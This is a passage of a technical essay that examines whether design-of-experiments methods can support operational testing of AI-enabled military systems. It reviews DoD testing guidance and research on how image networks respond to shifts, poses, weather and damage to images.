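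### What operational testers must now show

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains DOT&E's rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect in December 2024. It requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across the full space. A designed experiment used to supply that rationale through its statistical model, but the manual leaves testers to find one themselves. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says that manuals of this kind set out what testers have to do, while guidebooks explain how.

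The manual gives three examples of suitable methods, and DOE isn't among them. Differential testing compares similar programs and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a fault. Fuzz testing feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. Combinatorial testing covers interactions between input parameters, as a covering array does. The manual also suggests judging a test dataset by how much it differs from the training data, and by whether it lacks combinations of features that occur in the operational environment.

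Older requirements for statistical test design still apply alongside these examples, and the manual itself requires robust statistical analysis. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a sequence of actions from feedback on how well it achieves a goal. A drone whose control network learned to fly by trial and error therefore has no operational test manual written for its kind of AI. The department intends to extend the manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning when test procedures for them have matured.

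### The guidebook's case against interpolation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* contains the most detailed argument about design of experiments (DOE). The Pentagon's developmental test office published it in February 2025 as a statement of the test community's current consensus. It covers machine learning; the office regards AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software, which needs no new test methods.

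Testers can usually describe an aircraft's performance envelope as a range of altitudes, a range of speeds and a list of permissible weather. Performance inside the envelope changes smoothly and fairly slowly, and engineers know most of the exceptions. For example, they expect abrupt changes near Mach 1, the speed of sound, because of the physics, and they know from human factors research that two-way voice communication becomes much less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

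A tester who knows to expect trouble at Mach 1 can put several design points just below and just above it and fit separate models on either side. The office says that for most machine learning, no physical or empirical theory predicts where the equivalent of Mach 1 lies. Unacceptable performance may occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions rather than beginning at an outer edge. A tester would then struggle to find the bad regions and to describe them briefly to a commander.

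Testers still have some clues without a theory. The office itself tells them to look for gaps in the training data, and a recogniser trained without examples of haze is an obvious candidate for failure in haze. But testers can't tell from such a gap whether performance will collapse at a visibility of 5 km or 2 km, or only when haze coincides with a low sun.

Networks may also be brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can cause a sharp change in the output. The office concludes that some results will be impossible to reproduce in practice, because testers cannot recreate the input exactly. Seven factor settings describe a pass by the recogniser's drone, but a one-megapixel camera gives the network a million pixels in each frame. Two passes with the same settings produce different images, and the network may treat them differently.

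The office therefore concludes that DOE, covering arrays and response surface methods may not capture the range of a learned system's behaviour. It says that DOE requires testers to interpolate between design points, and assumes that the response is continuous and that the variance observed at those points can bound the interpolation error. Learned models do not always meet these assumptions, so DOE tends to overestimate their predictability and miss their worst behaviour.

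### Which steps apply to every designed experiment?

The word "interpolate" covers two different inferences. A tester who predicts the recogniser's performance at 2 km from runs at 1 km and 3 km assumes that performance changes smoothly with distance. A tester who predicts one of the 112 untested combinations from the 16 tested ones relies on sparsity and hierarchy instead. This second inference doesn't depend on smoothness, since categories such as tank and truck have no values between them. The guidebook's argument addresses the first inference, so the claim that networks violate sparsity or hierarchy needs separate evidence.

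Some designed experiments do neither. Testers who run all 128 combinations and ask only whether haze lowered the average across them can compare the hazy runs with the clear ones without predicting anything untested. Randomisation protects that comparison even if the network is brittle, meaning that small differences in texture and shadow change its answers. If the testers assign those differences to runs at random as far as they can, the differences increase the scatter without favouring either group. The testers may need more runs, but the estimated effect remains sound for the conditions in the test.

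Covering arrays don't fit the guidebook's argument well either, because they involve no fitted curve and no estimate of variance. The office is still right to doubt them for a network, but the only part of its reasoning that applies is that they can miss a jump in the network's behaviour inside a band of ranges.

"Continuous" is also too weak a word for what testers need, which is a useful limit on how steeply a network's scores can change. They lack such a limit. In a common kind of network, every step up to the final scores is continuous, so the scores have no true jumps. But they can still change so steeply that a tiny alteration to the image reverses the order of two labels, and the reported label switches from "tank" to "truck". Moreover, the recogniser's response is a detection probability over many images, which could change gently with range even if answers to single images flip back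 and forth. The office is quick to infer that a system's performance will be unpredictable because its model's outputs are sensitive, but only measurements can show how often one leads to the other.

The claim about variance is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose the testers make four passes at 1 km, which average 0.90, and four at 3 km, which average 0.80. The standard deviation within each group is s = 0.02. A straight line predicts 0.85 at 2 km. With n passes split equally between the two ranges, the usual 95 per cent interval for the average at the midpoint is

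0.85 ± t × s/√n

where t is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. For eight passes t is 2.45 and the interval is ±0.017. For eighty passes t is 1.99 and the interval shrinks to ±0.004.

If the true detection probability at 2 km is 0.30, these passes would not reveal it. The formula assumes a straight line and measures only how much repeated passes disagree at the two tested ranges. Ten times as many passes would make the estimate about four times as precise but leave it wrong, so the testers would overestimate the system's predictability.

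Competent statisticians know this and add runs at the centre of the design to check whether the line fits there. A run at 2 km would expose the failure in this example, but not a failure confined to ranges of 2.3 to 2.4 km. A Gaussian process, the more flexible surrogate described earlier, gives wider intervals away from its design points. However, testers usually estimate how quickly the response can vary from the same results, so if the results change only gradually across widely spaced points, the intervals between those points will be narrow too.

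All of this would also be true of a radar with an unsuspected dead zone at 2 km. A neural network changes the tester's reasons for trusting the model between the design points, but not the mathematics of the design. Careful testing at the design points cannot replace those reasons.

### Why average and worst-case performance need different tests

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that traditional DOE might describe average performance, but that worst-case performance requires a search in which each result helps to choose the next test. The department does not tell testers of AI to give up DOE, but average and worst-case performance do call for different data. Random sampling can easily miss a condition that makes up a thousandth of the recogniser's uses, because testers need about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it even once. If the recogniser detects 90 per cent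 of targets elsewhere and none in that condition, its average detection rate falls only from 90 to 89.91 per cent.

A targeted search finds failures more efficiently, but it distorts the estimate of the average failure rate. If a search concentrates on conditions suspected of causing failures and finds 40 in 100 simulated passes, the failure rate in service could still be one in ten thousand. Testers cannot simply pool these results with those from representative tests and report a percentage.

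A civilian operator might accept a very rare failure, but in war an enemy who discovers the condition that causes it will try to create that condition. If the enemy can do so in 30 per cent of engagements, the same recogniser's average falls to 0.63. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to share their failure modes, so many of them could fail at once. A hundred drones with identical software give a commander much less protection against such a failure than a hundred separately trained crews would.

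However, worst-case performance is a useful measure only within a defined envelope of operating conditions. Without one, any camera-based recogniser scores zero in some conditions, for instance when smoke hides the target completely. The guidebook itself explains why a network's envelope may be hard to define.

Its concession to DOE also needs a qualification, because a factorial experiment's average weights every combination equally, while troops may meet some combinations more often than others. The earlier haze example has four combinations with known detection probabilities, and the table gives each combination's share of the design and of two invented missions.

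| Condition | Detection probability | Design | Mostly clear, short-range mission | Often hazy, long-range mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range, clear | 0.95 | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Short range, hazy | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Long range, clear | 0.85 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Long range, hazy | 0.50 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **Average** | | **0.80** | **0.89** | **0.74** |

Testers can reweight the results to match the mission if they know what proportion of it each condition makes up, but Sparrow and colleagues object that these proportions are often unknown. If the mission includes ranges between the tested levels, testers also have to interpolate. DOE has an advantage when estimating averages because narrow failures between the tested points have a limited effect on them. A collapse over 1 per cent of the conditions of use can shift the average by at most one percentage point.

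### A second guidebook recommends DOE

Seven months later the same office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). This autonomy guidebook covers military machines that act independently in the physical world, whether through machine learning or complicated hand-written rules. Its three overarching methods are a repeated cycle of tests from early development to the finished system, modelling and simulation, and "scientific test and analysis techniques". The last is the Pentagon's name for statistical test planning and analysis, which includes DOE. The office notes that the department's regulations require these techniques, and recommends DOE for exploring a vast operational space with fewer tests.

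The office seems to have reversed itself mostly because its two guidebooks address different questions. The autonomy guidebook covers how to plan a test programme when weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates could combine in billions or trillions of ways. Choosing runs deliberately is better than repeating convenient ones, even if the results cannot describe every untested condition. The AI guidebook covers how far anyone may trust inferences from those runs. A test team can therefore use DOE to choose its flights and still decline to interpolate between the results.

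The autonomy guidebook's lists of helpful methods for each challenge support this reading. Statistical techniques come first on the list for test coverage but do not appear on the list for "black box" components, such as learned models whose reasoning testers cannot inspect. For these components, the office recommends methods including adversarial testing, automated searches for outliers and boundaries, and monitoring during operation. Its example is a vehicle whose vision system has learned to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. A designed experiment would expose this if the testers had made colour a factor, but they would need to suspect colour first.

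The office also acknowledges that coverage becomes harder when performance is sensitive to small changes in conditions or inputs, and it tells testers to check surrogate models for overfitting. But under "Costs, Limitations, and Assumptions", its section on statistical techniques lists only the initial time and money required and the need for expertise. It doesn't repeat the warning about smoothness that the office had given in February. A team testing a drone with a learned recogniser needs both guidebooks, because a team that read only the autonomy guidebook could easily trust a fitted model too much.

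The wording of the two guidebooks conflicts on comprehensive testing. The autonomy guidebook says that black-box components may require comprehensive testing of the whole system, because no physics model predicts their outputs. The AI guidebook says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, calls such testing only "challenging". "Comprehensive" might mean thorough in one guidebook and exhaustive in the other. If it means the same in both, the office is telling testers that they may need to do testing that it considers infeasible for many AI components.

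Testing the whole system can reveal failures that testing its parts cannot. NVIDIA, whose chips and software many developers of self-driving cars use, told the National Academies' committee that several networks in one system can fail from a common cause. If two recognisers each miss one target in a hundred and their errors are independent, both miss the same target one time in ten thousand. If the same glare blinds both, they could miss it together as often as one time in a hundred. Testers who measured each network separately and multiplied the failure rates could therefore underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of up to a hundred.

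### The assumptions behind 240 testing practices

For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 military testing practices and examined each for assumptions about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. Their subject is agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources of information.

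Richard and colleagues found eight assumptions behind established test methods, several of which correspond to the statistical assumptions of design of experiments (DOE). They argue that testers must be able to divide or limit the possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent them all, though they need not list every one. The methods also assume that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, that evidence remains valid until somebody declares a change to the system, and that a component behaves in the assembled system much as it did alone. Richard and colleagues conclude that agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions.

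One of their scenarios shows how a reasonable-looking test level can hide a failure. An agent that helps to command a force proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes removing the unit that is screening the main force, an hour before the main force goes into action. A tester who classified both as "unit reassignments" and tried only the first would learn nothing about the second. Combinatorial testing depends on a similar judgement whenever testers group different inputs into one level.

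Agents create a further difficulty for experiments because they choose some of their own inputs. Suppose testers vary the weather to see how it affects the accuracy of an agent's picture of shipping in an area. In bad weather the agent may consult different sensors, so any change in accuracy would reflect both the weather and the agent's choice of sensors. If the testers assign the weather at random, they can still measure its total effect, but they cannot attribute that effect to the weather alone.

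These findings apply only partly to the networks in most weapons. Richard and colleagues exclude classical machine learning. A recogniser with fixed weights does not accumulate memories or choose which databases to consult, so between updates its test evidence does not go out of date merely because the system has been running. The problem it most clearly shares with an agent is that its possible inputs are hard to divide into groups that it will treat alike. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, without running experiments. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the problems.

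## Does a perception network's performance change smoothly with operating conditions?

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI warns about sensitive outputs, but the performance that testers measure is several steps removed from those outputs. The network computes a numerical score from an image, and the score determines a decision such as "tank" or "no tank". The response in a designed experiment is the share of correct decisions over many images. One of these can jump while another changes smoothly.

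### Scores, decisions and detection rates

In a common image network, the score doesn't jump as pixel values change, but it can change very steeply. If each layer can multiply the difference between two inputs by up to L, then n layers can multiply it by up to Lⁿ. With L = 1.5 and 50 layers, the limit is about 640 million. Real changes in an image rarely come close to this limit, because they would have to line up with the most sensitive direction at every layer, but a limit this large gives a tester no practical assurance that the score will change gradually.

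A change that looks tiny to a person may also be a large change in pixel values. If a camera turns just enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the brightness of every pixel along a sharp edge can change completely.

The decision step adds a jump, because a detector reports an object only when its score passes a threshold. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) gives an example from a detector that searches for whatever the user describes in words. The detector drew the same box around a person beside a food truck whether the user asked for a "human" or a "person", but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". With a threshold of 0.10, it reported the person only when the user typed "person". This example changed the wording and not the image, but the threshold applies in the same way whatever changes the score. If a tank's score falls from 0.11 to 0.09 as the range grows, the detector stops reporting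 the tank.

A change in wording often made another detector in *LexiDet-OVD* lose an object altogether, but rarely shifted the box when the detector still found the object. Its boxes for two wordings overlapped by 94 per cent on average when both wordings led it to the object, and by 58 per cent when misses counted as zero overlap.

### How sharp failures can average to a smooth curve

Suppose that in each scene the drone's recogniser detects a tank at every range up to some cut-off and never beyond it. The cut-off R differs between scenes because the shadows, the background and the tank's paintwork differ. If the cut-offs follow a normal distribution with mean r₀ and standard deviation σ, the detection rate at range r is the share of scenes whose cut-off lies beyond r:

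P(R > r) = Φ((r₀ − r)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The detection rate is therefore a smooth curve, even though the result in each scene is a step.

With r₀ = 2.5 km and σ = 400 m, the detection rate is 0.98 at 1.7 km, 0.84 at 2.1 km, 0.50 at 2.5 km, 0.16 at 2.9 km and 0.02 at 3.3 km. The curve bends most sharply one standard deviation either side of r₀, where its second derivative has size 0.242/σ². Putting this into the earlier bound for straight-line interpolation gives

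error ≤ (h²/8) × 0.242/σ² ≈ 0.03 × (h/σ)²

where h is the distance between tested ranges. Tests every 400 m keep the error below about 0.03, and tests every 800 m keep it below about 0.12. If the cut-offs varied by only 10 m between scenes, testers would need a design point every 10 m for the same assurance as 400 m gives here. So the spacing they need depends on how much the cut-offs vary, and they can estimate that by flying towards the target in a number of different scenes and noting where detection begins.

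The argument holds even if a scene has no single cut-off, since a detector may find the tank, lose it and find it again as the drone approaches. Between any two ranges, the detection rate can change by no more than the share of scenes in which the decision changes. It usually changes by less, because some scenes switch from miss to detection while others switch from detection to miss.

This smoothness is hard to see in a small sample. With ten scenes and one pass each, the measured detection rate changes in steps of at least 0.1, and its standard error near r₀ is 0.16. A tester could easily mistake one of those steps for a jump in the underlying curve.

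### When averaging fails

Suppose a drone that watches the same bridge every day looks ten times, from 2.5 km, for a tank parked beside the bridge. If every look were a new scene, the chance of missing the tank all ten times would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the background, light and tank stay the same, the chance is one in two, because all ten looks share one cut-off range. The smooth curve correctly describes performance across many bridges, but at this bridge performance changes abruptly at the cut-off.

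An opponent can also choose the scene. Suppose a tank crew has 20 hiding places with independent cut-offs and uses a captured copy of the recogniser to pick the one with the shortest cut-off. The recogniser then detects the tank at range r only if all 20 cut-offs lie beyond r, which has probability Φ((r₀ − r)/σ)²⁰. At 2 km the detection rate falls from 0.89 to 0.11. The new curve is still smooth, but testers who chose hiding places at random would have measured the original curve, which overstates detection against this crew.

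Testers may leave out the variation between scenes by testing only one. If they use one tank in one field and the recogniser's cut-off for that scene happens to be 2.9 km, they will record perfect detection at 2.5 km, even though the recogniser fails at that range in half of all scenes. Extra passes over the same tank will make them more confident in this result.

Finally, the cut-offs may coincide because something affects every scene at once. If the camera's software switches to a coarser image at 2.5 km, most detections may disappear at that range, and the average will jump too. Similarly, infrared cameras show differences in apparent temperature, and around dawn and dusk a vehicle can briefly match the ground behind it, so many targets fade at about the same time. Engineers know about both effects in advance, as they do about Mach 1, and can put extra design points around them.

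### How sharply decisions changed in early experiments

Several experiments from 2017 and 2018 measured how networks respond to changes within a single scene. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They cut a square out of each photograph, then cut out a second square shifted diagonally by one pixel. In five widely used networks, the shift changed the top label for 5 to 14 per cent of the images. When they shrank the photographs and moved them by one pixel inside a black frame, the figure reached about 30 per cent for some networks. That test was harsher partly because the networks had not trained on pictures in black frames.

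Azulay and Weiss traced much of the problem to subsampling, in which a network keeps only one value in every few as it processes an image. Shifting the image changes which values the network keeps. One of their networks subsampled by a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expected its output to stay exactly the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured average and worst-case accuracy on ImageNet photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width. A standard network, ResNet-50, labelled 76 per cent of the original photographs correctly and 63 per cent after random rotations and shifts. When they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each photograph and counted it as correct only if the network succeeded every time, accuracy was 31 per cent.

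On the same photograph, the network could fail at one rotation, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again beyond that. Success at two angles is therefore little evidence that the network will succeed at the angles between them on that photograph. Yet random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by only 13 percentage points on average, and only a few rotations and shifts caused errors on most images. This is roughly what the averaging argument predicts. A tester could use a fitted curve to give a reasonable average for random rotations and still not know which rotation would make the network fail on a given target.

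Object pose is closer to a military tester's problem, because a drone sees a vehicle from many directions. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used computer graphics to place 30 objects, including 20 vehicles, at random positions and orientations. The network had correctly labelled 83 per cent of pictures from ordinary viewpoints. For the median object, it was right in only 3 per cent of the random poses. Many of these poses put the object upside down or far from the camera, so the 3 per cent figure can't be used to estimate the network's accuracy on parked tanks.

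Their next experiment is more useful for judging smoothness. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had labelled correctly and varied one feature of the pose at a time, holding the others constant.

| What changed | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 4.5 pixels |
| Apparent size | 5.4% |
| Rotation about a vertical axis (yaw) | 10.3° |
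| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 8.0° |
| Tilt to one side (roll) | 9.2° |

Alcorn and colleagues tried 100 random values of each feature, so the true distance to the nearest error could be even smaller. In the worked example, a straight line between the recogniser's results at depression angles of 15° and 45° would span 30°, several times the change that was enough to cause an error in their study.

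Averaging over vehicles would have removed only part of this sharpness, because the network often failed on different vehicles in the same poses. In one comparison, it failed on all 15 four-wheeled vehicles in 83 per cent of the sampled poses. When failures are shared, the spread σ between targets is small, and the average can stay steep. This result comes from a network trained mostly on photographs that people had chosen to take, which rarely show a vehicle from underneath. Extra training on unusual poses cut the error on the same objects from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but the error on new objects of the same classes was still 89 per cent.

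### What newer networks have improved

Networks have since become less sensitive to small shifts, though not uniformly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the frame of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, as a slight turn of the camera would. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed. ConvNeXt-L is a large modern network, DINOv2 learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images, and AFC's design reduces the errors from subsampling.

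| Network | Accuracy | Label changed by a random 1-pixel shift | Label changed by the worst 1-pixel shift | Label changed by a random 9-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

DINOv2 changed its label less than half as often as ResNet-50. A large training set doesn't guarantee this stability. OpenCLIP learned from about two billion images, but it changed its label for 5.6 per cent of images after a random one-pixel shift, about as often as ResNet-50.

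If each image's label changed at a single cut-off, and the cut-offs were spread evenly, a shift nine times as large would change about nine times as many labels. For DINOv2, it changed fewer than twice as many (last column). This is probably because a small group of images sit close to the boundary between two labels and flip back and forth as the picture moves, while most images stay well away from it. These flips largely cancel out in an average. Even if none did, a random one-pixel shift could not have changed DINOv2's accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points.

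A network's label can also be more stable than the internal representation behind it. Shifman and Weiss used the representation that each network computes for an image to look up the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture in 38 per cent of cases, but changed the label in only 6.6 per cent. The label doesn't reflect changes in the representation that don't cross a boundary between classes. A developer who reuses the representation for another purpose, such as telling one type of tank from another, could find it less stable.

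Crop selection, the paper's own remedy, needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the image and sends only the highest-scoring one to the network. When the camera moves by a pixel, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. Crop selection lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) continued this progress by applying the idea behind AFC to vision transformers, the type of network that now dominates image recognition. Its network kept a higher worst-case accuracy than several standard transformers when the camera's view moved by either whole pixels or fractions of a pixel. Among those standard transformers, an ordinary vision transformer was affected most by whole-pixel shifts but was one of the better ones for fractional shifts, so a tester can't assume that a network which tolerates one kind of small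 movement will tolerate another.

*DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. It also did best among the compared networks on artificially damaged images. After these gains, the failures that Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018 are a poor guide to how often a current network fails. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show how suddenly the remaining failures begin as conditions change.

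### Fog, noise and other graded conditions

To see how performance changes with a condition, experimenters need to vary that condition in steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard way to do this for images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, motion blur and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. Researchers test a network on all 75 combinations without training it on any of them.

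The benchmark's headline score adds up a network's errors over the five levels and divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. The total can hide a sudden jump in error between levels, which matters for interpolation. A network with error rates of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent gets the same score as one with 20, 20, 20, 70 and 70 per cent, though the second network's error rate jumps from 20 to 70 per cent between levels 3 and 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the stability of individual decisions separately, as the probability that the label changes between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing sequence. They found that networks ranked differently on stability than on damaged images, which is a good reason for testers to measure both.

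The performance of current object detectors declines in a fairly orderly way as images get worse. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on everyday photographs with five levels of damage. Each image received one kind of damage, so the results were averaged over kinds of damage as well as images. Performance fell systematically with severity in all four detectors, although the size of the drop varied greatly between kinds of damage. A tester would therefore have some grounds for fitting a curve to these results to predict average performance at an intermediate level of damage.

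The same team's second study found that the levels of damage were unevenly spaced, so such curves can mislead. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied 59 kinds of damage to 5,000 photographs and measured how much each level altered them. For spatter on the lens, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is lower for more altered images, fell from 38.7 decibels at level 1 to 24.8 at level 2, then only to 22.5 at level 3. If a detector's performance declined steadily with the amount of spatter, it would appear to drop sharply between levels 1 and 2. For changes in colour saturation, level 3 altered the images less than level 2 did, so a smooth response could appear to go down and up again.

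The choice of scale matters just as much for haze in a military test. A tester can't interpolate between levels named "light", "moderate" and "heavy". Visibility in metres is a numerical factor, but equal steps in visibility don't necessarily make recognition harder by equal amounts. Becker and colleagues likewise warn that their own image measures describe the damage to an image but don't predict its effect on a detector.

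They also found abrupt failures from simulated faults in the camera and its electronics, such as broken sensors, memory errors and damaged data cables. These faults can destroy much of the image at once, in every scene. Detectors also sometimes stayed fairly stable over the five standard levels, then declined sharply beyond the strongest. A smooth curve within the tested range is therefore weak evidence about performance outside it.

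Mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of detector performance, adds a further layer of averaging. It combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across a wide range of confidence thresholds. It depends on the order of the confidence scores, not on their size. If haze lowers every score by 0.1, the mAP stays the same, but a fielded recogniser with a fixed threshold of 0.5 loses every target that had scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Testers need the detection rate at the threshold the armed forces will use, and that rate may change much more steeply than a published mAP curve.

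Weather studies often test no intermediate conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime driving scenes. Compared with clear weather, the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell by 3 per cent in fog, 35 per cent in rain, 24 per cent in snow and 63 per cent at night. For trucks at night it fell by 90 per cent. A two-level design would easily find main effects this large. But "day" and "night" are categories here, so the results don't show whether DETR's detection of trucks worsens gradually through the evening or within a few minutes of sunset. A commander who has to decide when to stop relying on the system would need tests at several measured light levels.

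Some averages are regular enough for a statistical model to predict. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, measured the share of inputs that each of five networks still handled correctly after changes such as blur, brightness and scale. One of the networks was YOLOv11, tested on 1,000 driving images. They fitted a surrogate model to tests with one or two changes at a time and used it to predict the results of tests with three. More than 90 per cent of its errors were within 0.1. That figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts new tests, because about 90 of the 216 tests for each network had been used to fit it. The fitting data also included every severity level, so the predictions were for new combinations of levels, not for values between them. Testing at five or six levels, as in this experiment and the benchmarks above, cannot rule out failure in a narrow range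 between two of them.

### Radar images of military vehicles

These experiments used ordinary photographs, driving scenes, handwritten digits, text and computer graphics. The best-known public dataset from a military sensor is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which American government researchers collected in the 1990s. It contains synthetic aperture radar images of tanks and other vehicles. This type of radar combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed picture of the ground.

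In the usual MSTAR experiment, researchers train a recogniser on ten types of vehicle seen at a depression angle of 17° and test it at 15°. Tests under "extended operating conditions" depart further from the training images. Common versions raise the depression angle to 30°, use different variants of the same vehicle type, or change the vehicles' external equipment.

The depression angles in MSTAR are poorly spaced for testing smoothness. Two of them, 15° and 17°, are so close that success at 15° provides little evidence about other angles. The next is 30°, and good results at both 17° and 30° would not rule out a failure at 23°. There is some physical reason to worry about such gaps with radar, because flat plates and corners on a vehicle reflect strongly in some directions and hardly at all a few degrees away. MSTAR is much better for studying the effect of the direction a vehicle faces,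 since it has images from all the way around each vehicle in small steps. The vehicle's variant is a category, so a tester cannot fit a curve across variants and must obtain examples of each one that matters.

For most of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, every image shows the same physical vehicle. The hundreds of images vary in the direction it faces, but not in the dents, fuel drums and stowed equipment that distinguish one tank from another. If those details change the point at which recognition fails, a curve from MSTAR could be steeper than the average for a whole tank force, or could drop in the wrong place.

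## Are a few factors and simple interactions enough to explain what a network does?

A recogniser's detection rate could change smoothly with range, but in a different way for every combination of haze, camouflage and sun angle. A small test design therefore needs sparsity, hierarchy and heredity as well as smoothness. Most research on whether networks have these properties looks at the parts of a single input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Fewer studies vary conditions such as fog and lighting, as a tester would.

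### Interactions between the parts of one input

Researchers measure these interactions by masking some patches of an image with an average colour, or some words with a blank, and recording how the network's score changes. Suppose a recogniser's score for "tank" is 0 with the whole image masked, 1 with only the gun barrel visible, 1 with only the tracks visible and 5 with both. The separate effects add up to 2, so the interaction between barrel and tracks is the remaining 3.

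Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply the same idea to any set S of parts. If v(T) is the score when only the parts in T are visible, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) [v(T) − v(∅)], summed over every subset T of S

Here |S|, the order of the interaction, is the number of parts in S, and v(∅) is the score with everything masked. The formula takes the score with all of S visible and subtracts whatever smaller groups of parts already explain. Adding v(∅) to all the interactions among the visible parts gives the exact score. This is true of any network, so such a description is evidence of simplicity only if few of its terms are large.

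Ren and colleagues chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences, which gives 1,023 possible interactions per sentence, counting the effects of single words. They tested three language models and counted an interaction as strong if it exceeded 5 per cent of the largest one. They found between 29 and 51 strong interactions per sentence on average. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure and reports about 22 in each image of a handwritten digit and 46 in each small colour photograph. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 50 to 150 per input for newer language models.

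These numbers are small compared with 1,023, but they still require many test runs. Estimating 29 effects and a mean takes at least 30 runs, even if the tester knows in advance which 29 effects to estimate.

### What the sparsity proof assumes

Ren and colleagues also prove that a network's interactions must be sparse if it meets three conditions. First, no interaction involves more than M parts, where M is smaller than the total number n. Second, the average score rises, or at least never falls, as more of the input becomes visible. Third, the score doesn't collapse under masking. If ū(m) is the average score with m parts visible, measured from the fully masked score, then for any smaller number m′

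ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p × ū(m)

In the language models studied, p was around 0.9 to 1.5. With p = 1.5, masking half the words must leave at least 35 per cent of the score on average.

The proof works with totals. Let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of order k. A set of k parts contributes to the score only when all k are visible, so

ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] × A(k), summed over k from 1 to M

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from m. The second and third conditions keep every ū(m) between zero and m^p × ū(1). The first condition limits how many totals are unknown. Together they stop the totals from growing exponentially with n. If τ is the threshold for a strong interaction, the number of strong interactions of order k is then at most

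|A(k)| / (τ × |η|)

where η is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative interactions cancel.

Ten words have 120 three-word interactions. Suppose that their effects sum to 6 and that the threshold for a strong interaction, τ, is 0.1. If all the effects have the same sign, at most 60 interactions can be strong. If nine tenths of the effect cancels, the limit rises to 600, which is more than the number of interactions and so rules nothing out. Such cancellation does occur in language models. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning one (training it further for a particular task) first removes many interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancel. These tend to involve many words. After roughly the first thousand training steps, fine-tuning gradually adds new interactions of the same kind.

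The first condition assumes part of what is in dispute, since a tester mainly wants to know whether complicated interactions exist. How much it assumes depends on M. Ren and colleagues set M to 9 in their experiment with ten words, which excludes only one interaction out of 1,023. For an image with hundreds of patches, a small M would exclude nearly all possible interactions by assumption. They defend the condition by pointing out that an interaction among 100 parts would disappear if any one were masked, so it would probably be an accident of the training data. Their measurements on language models also showed high-order interactions close to zero.

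| Language model | Sentences that met the second condition | Average number of strong interactions | Average limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
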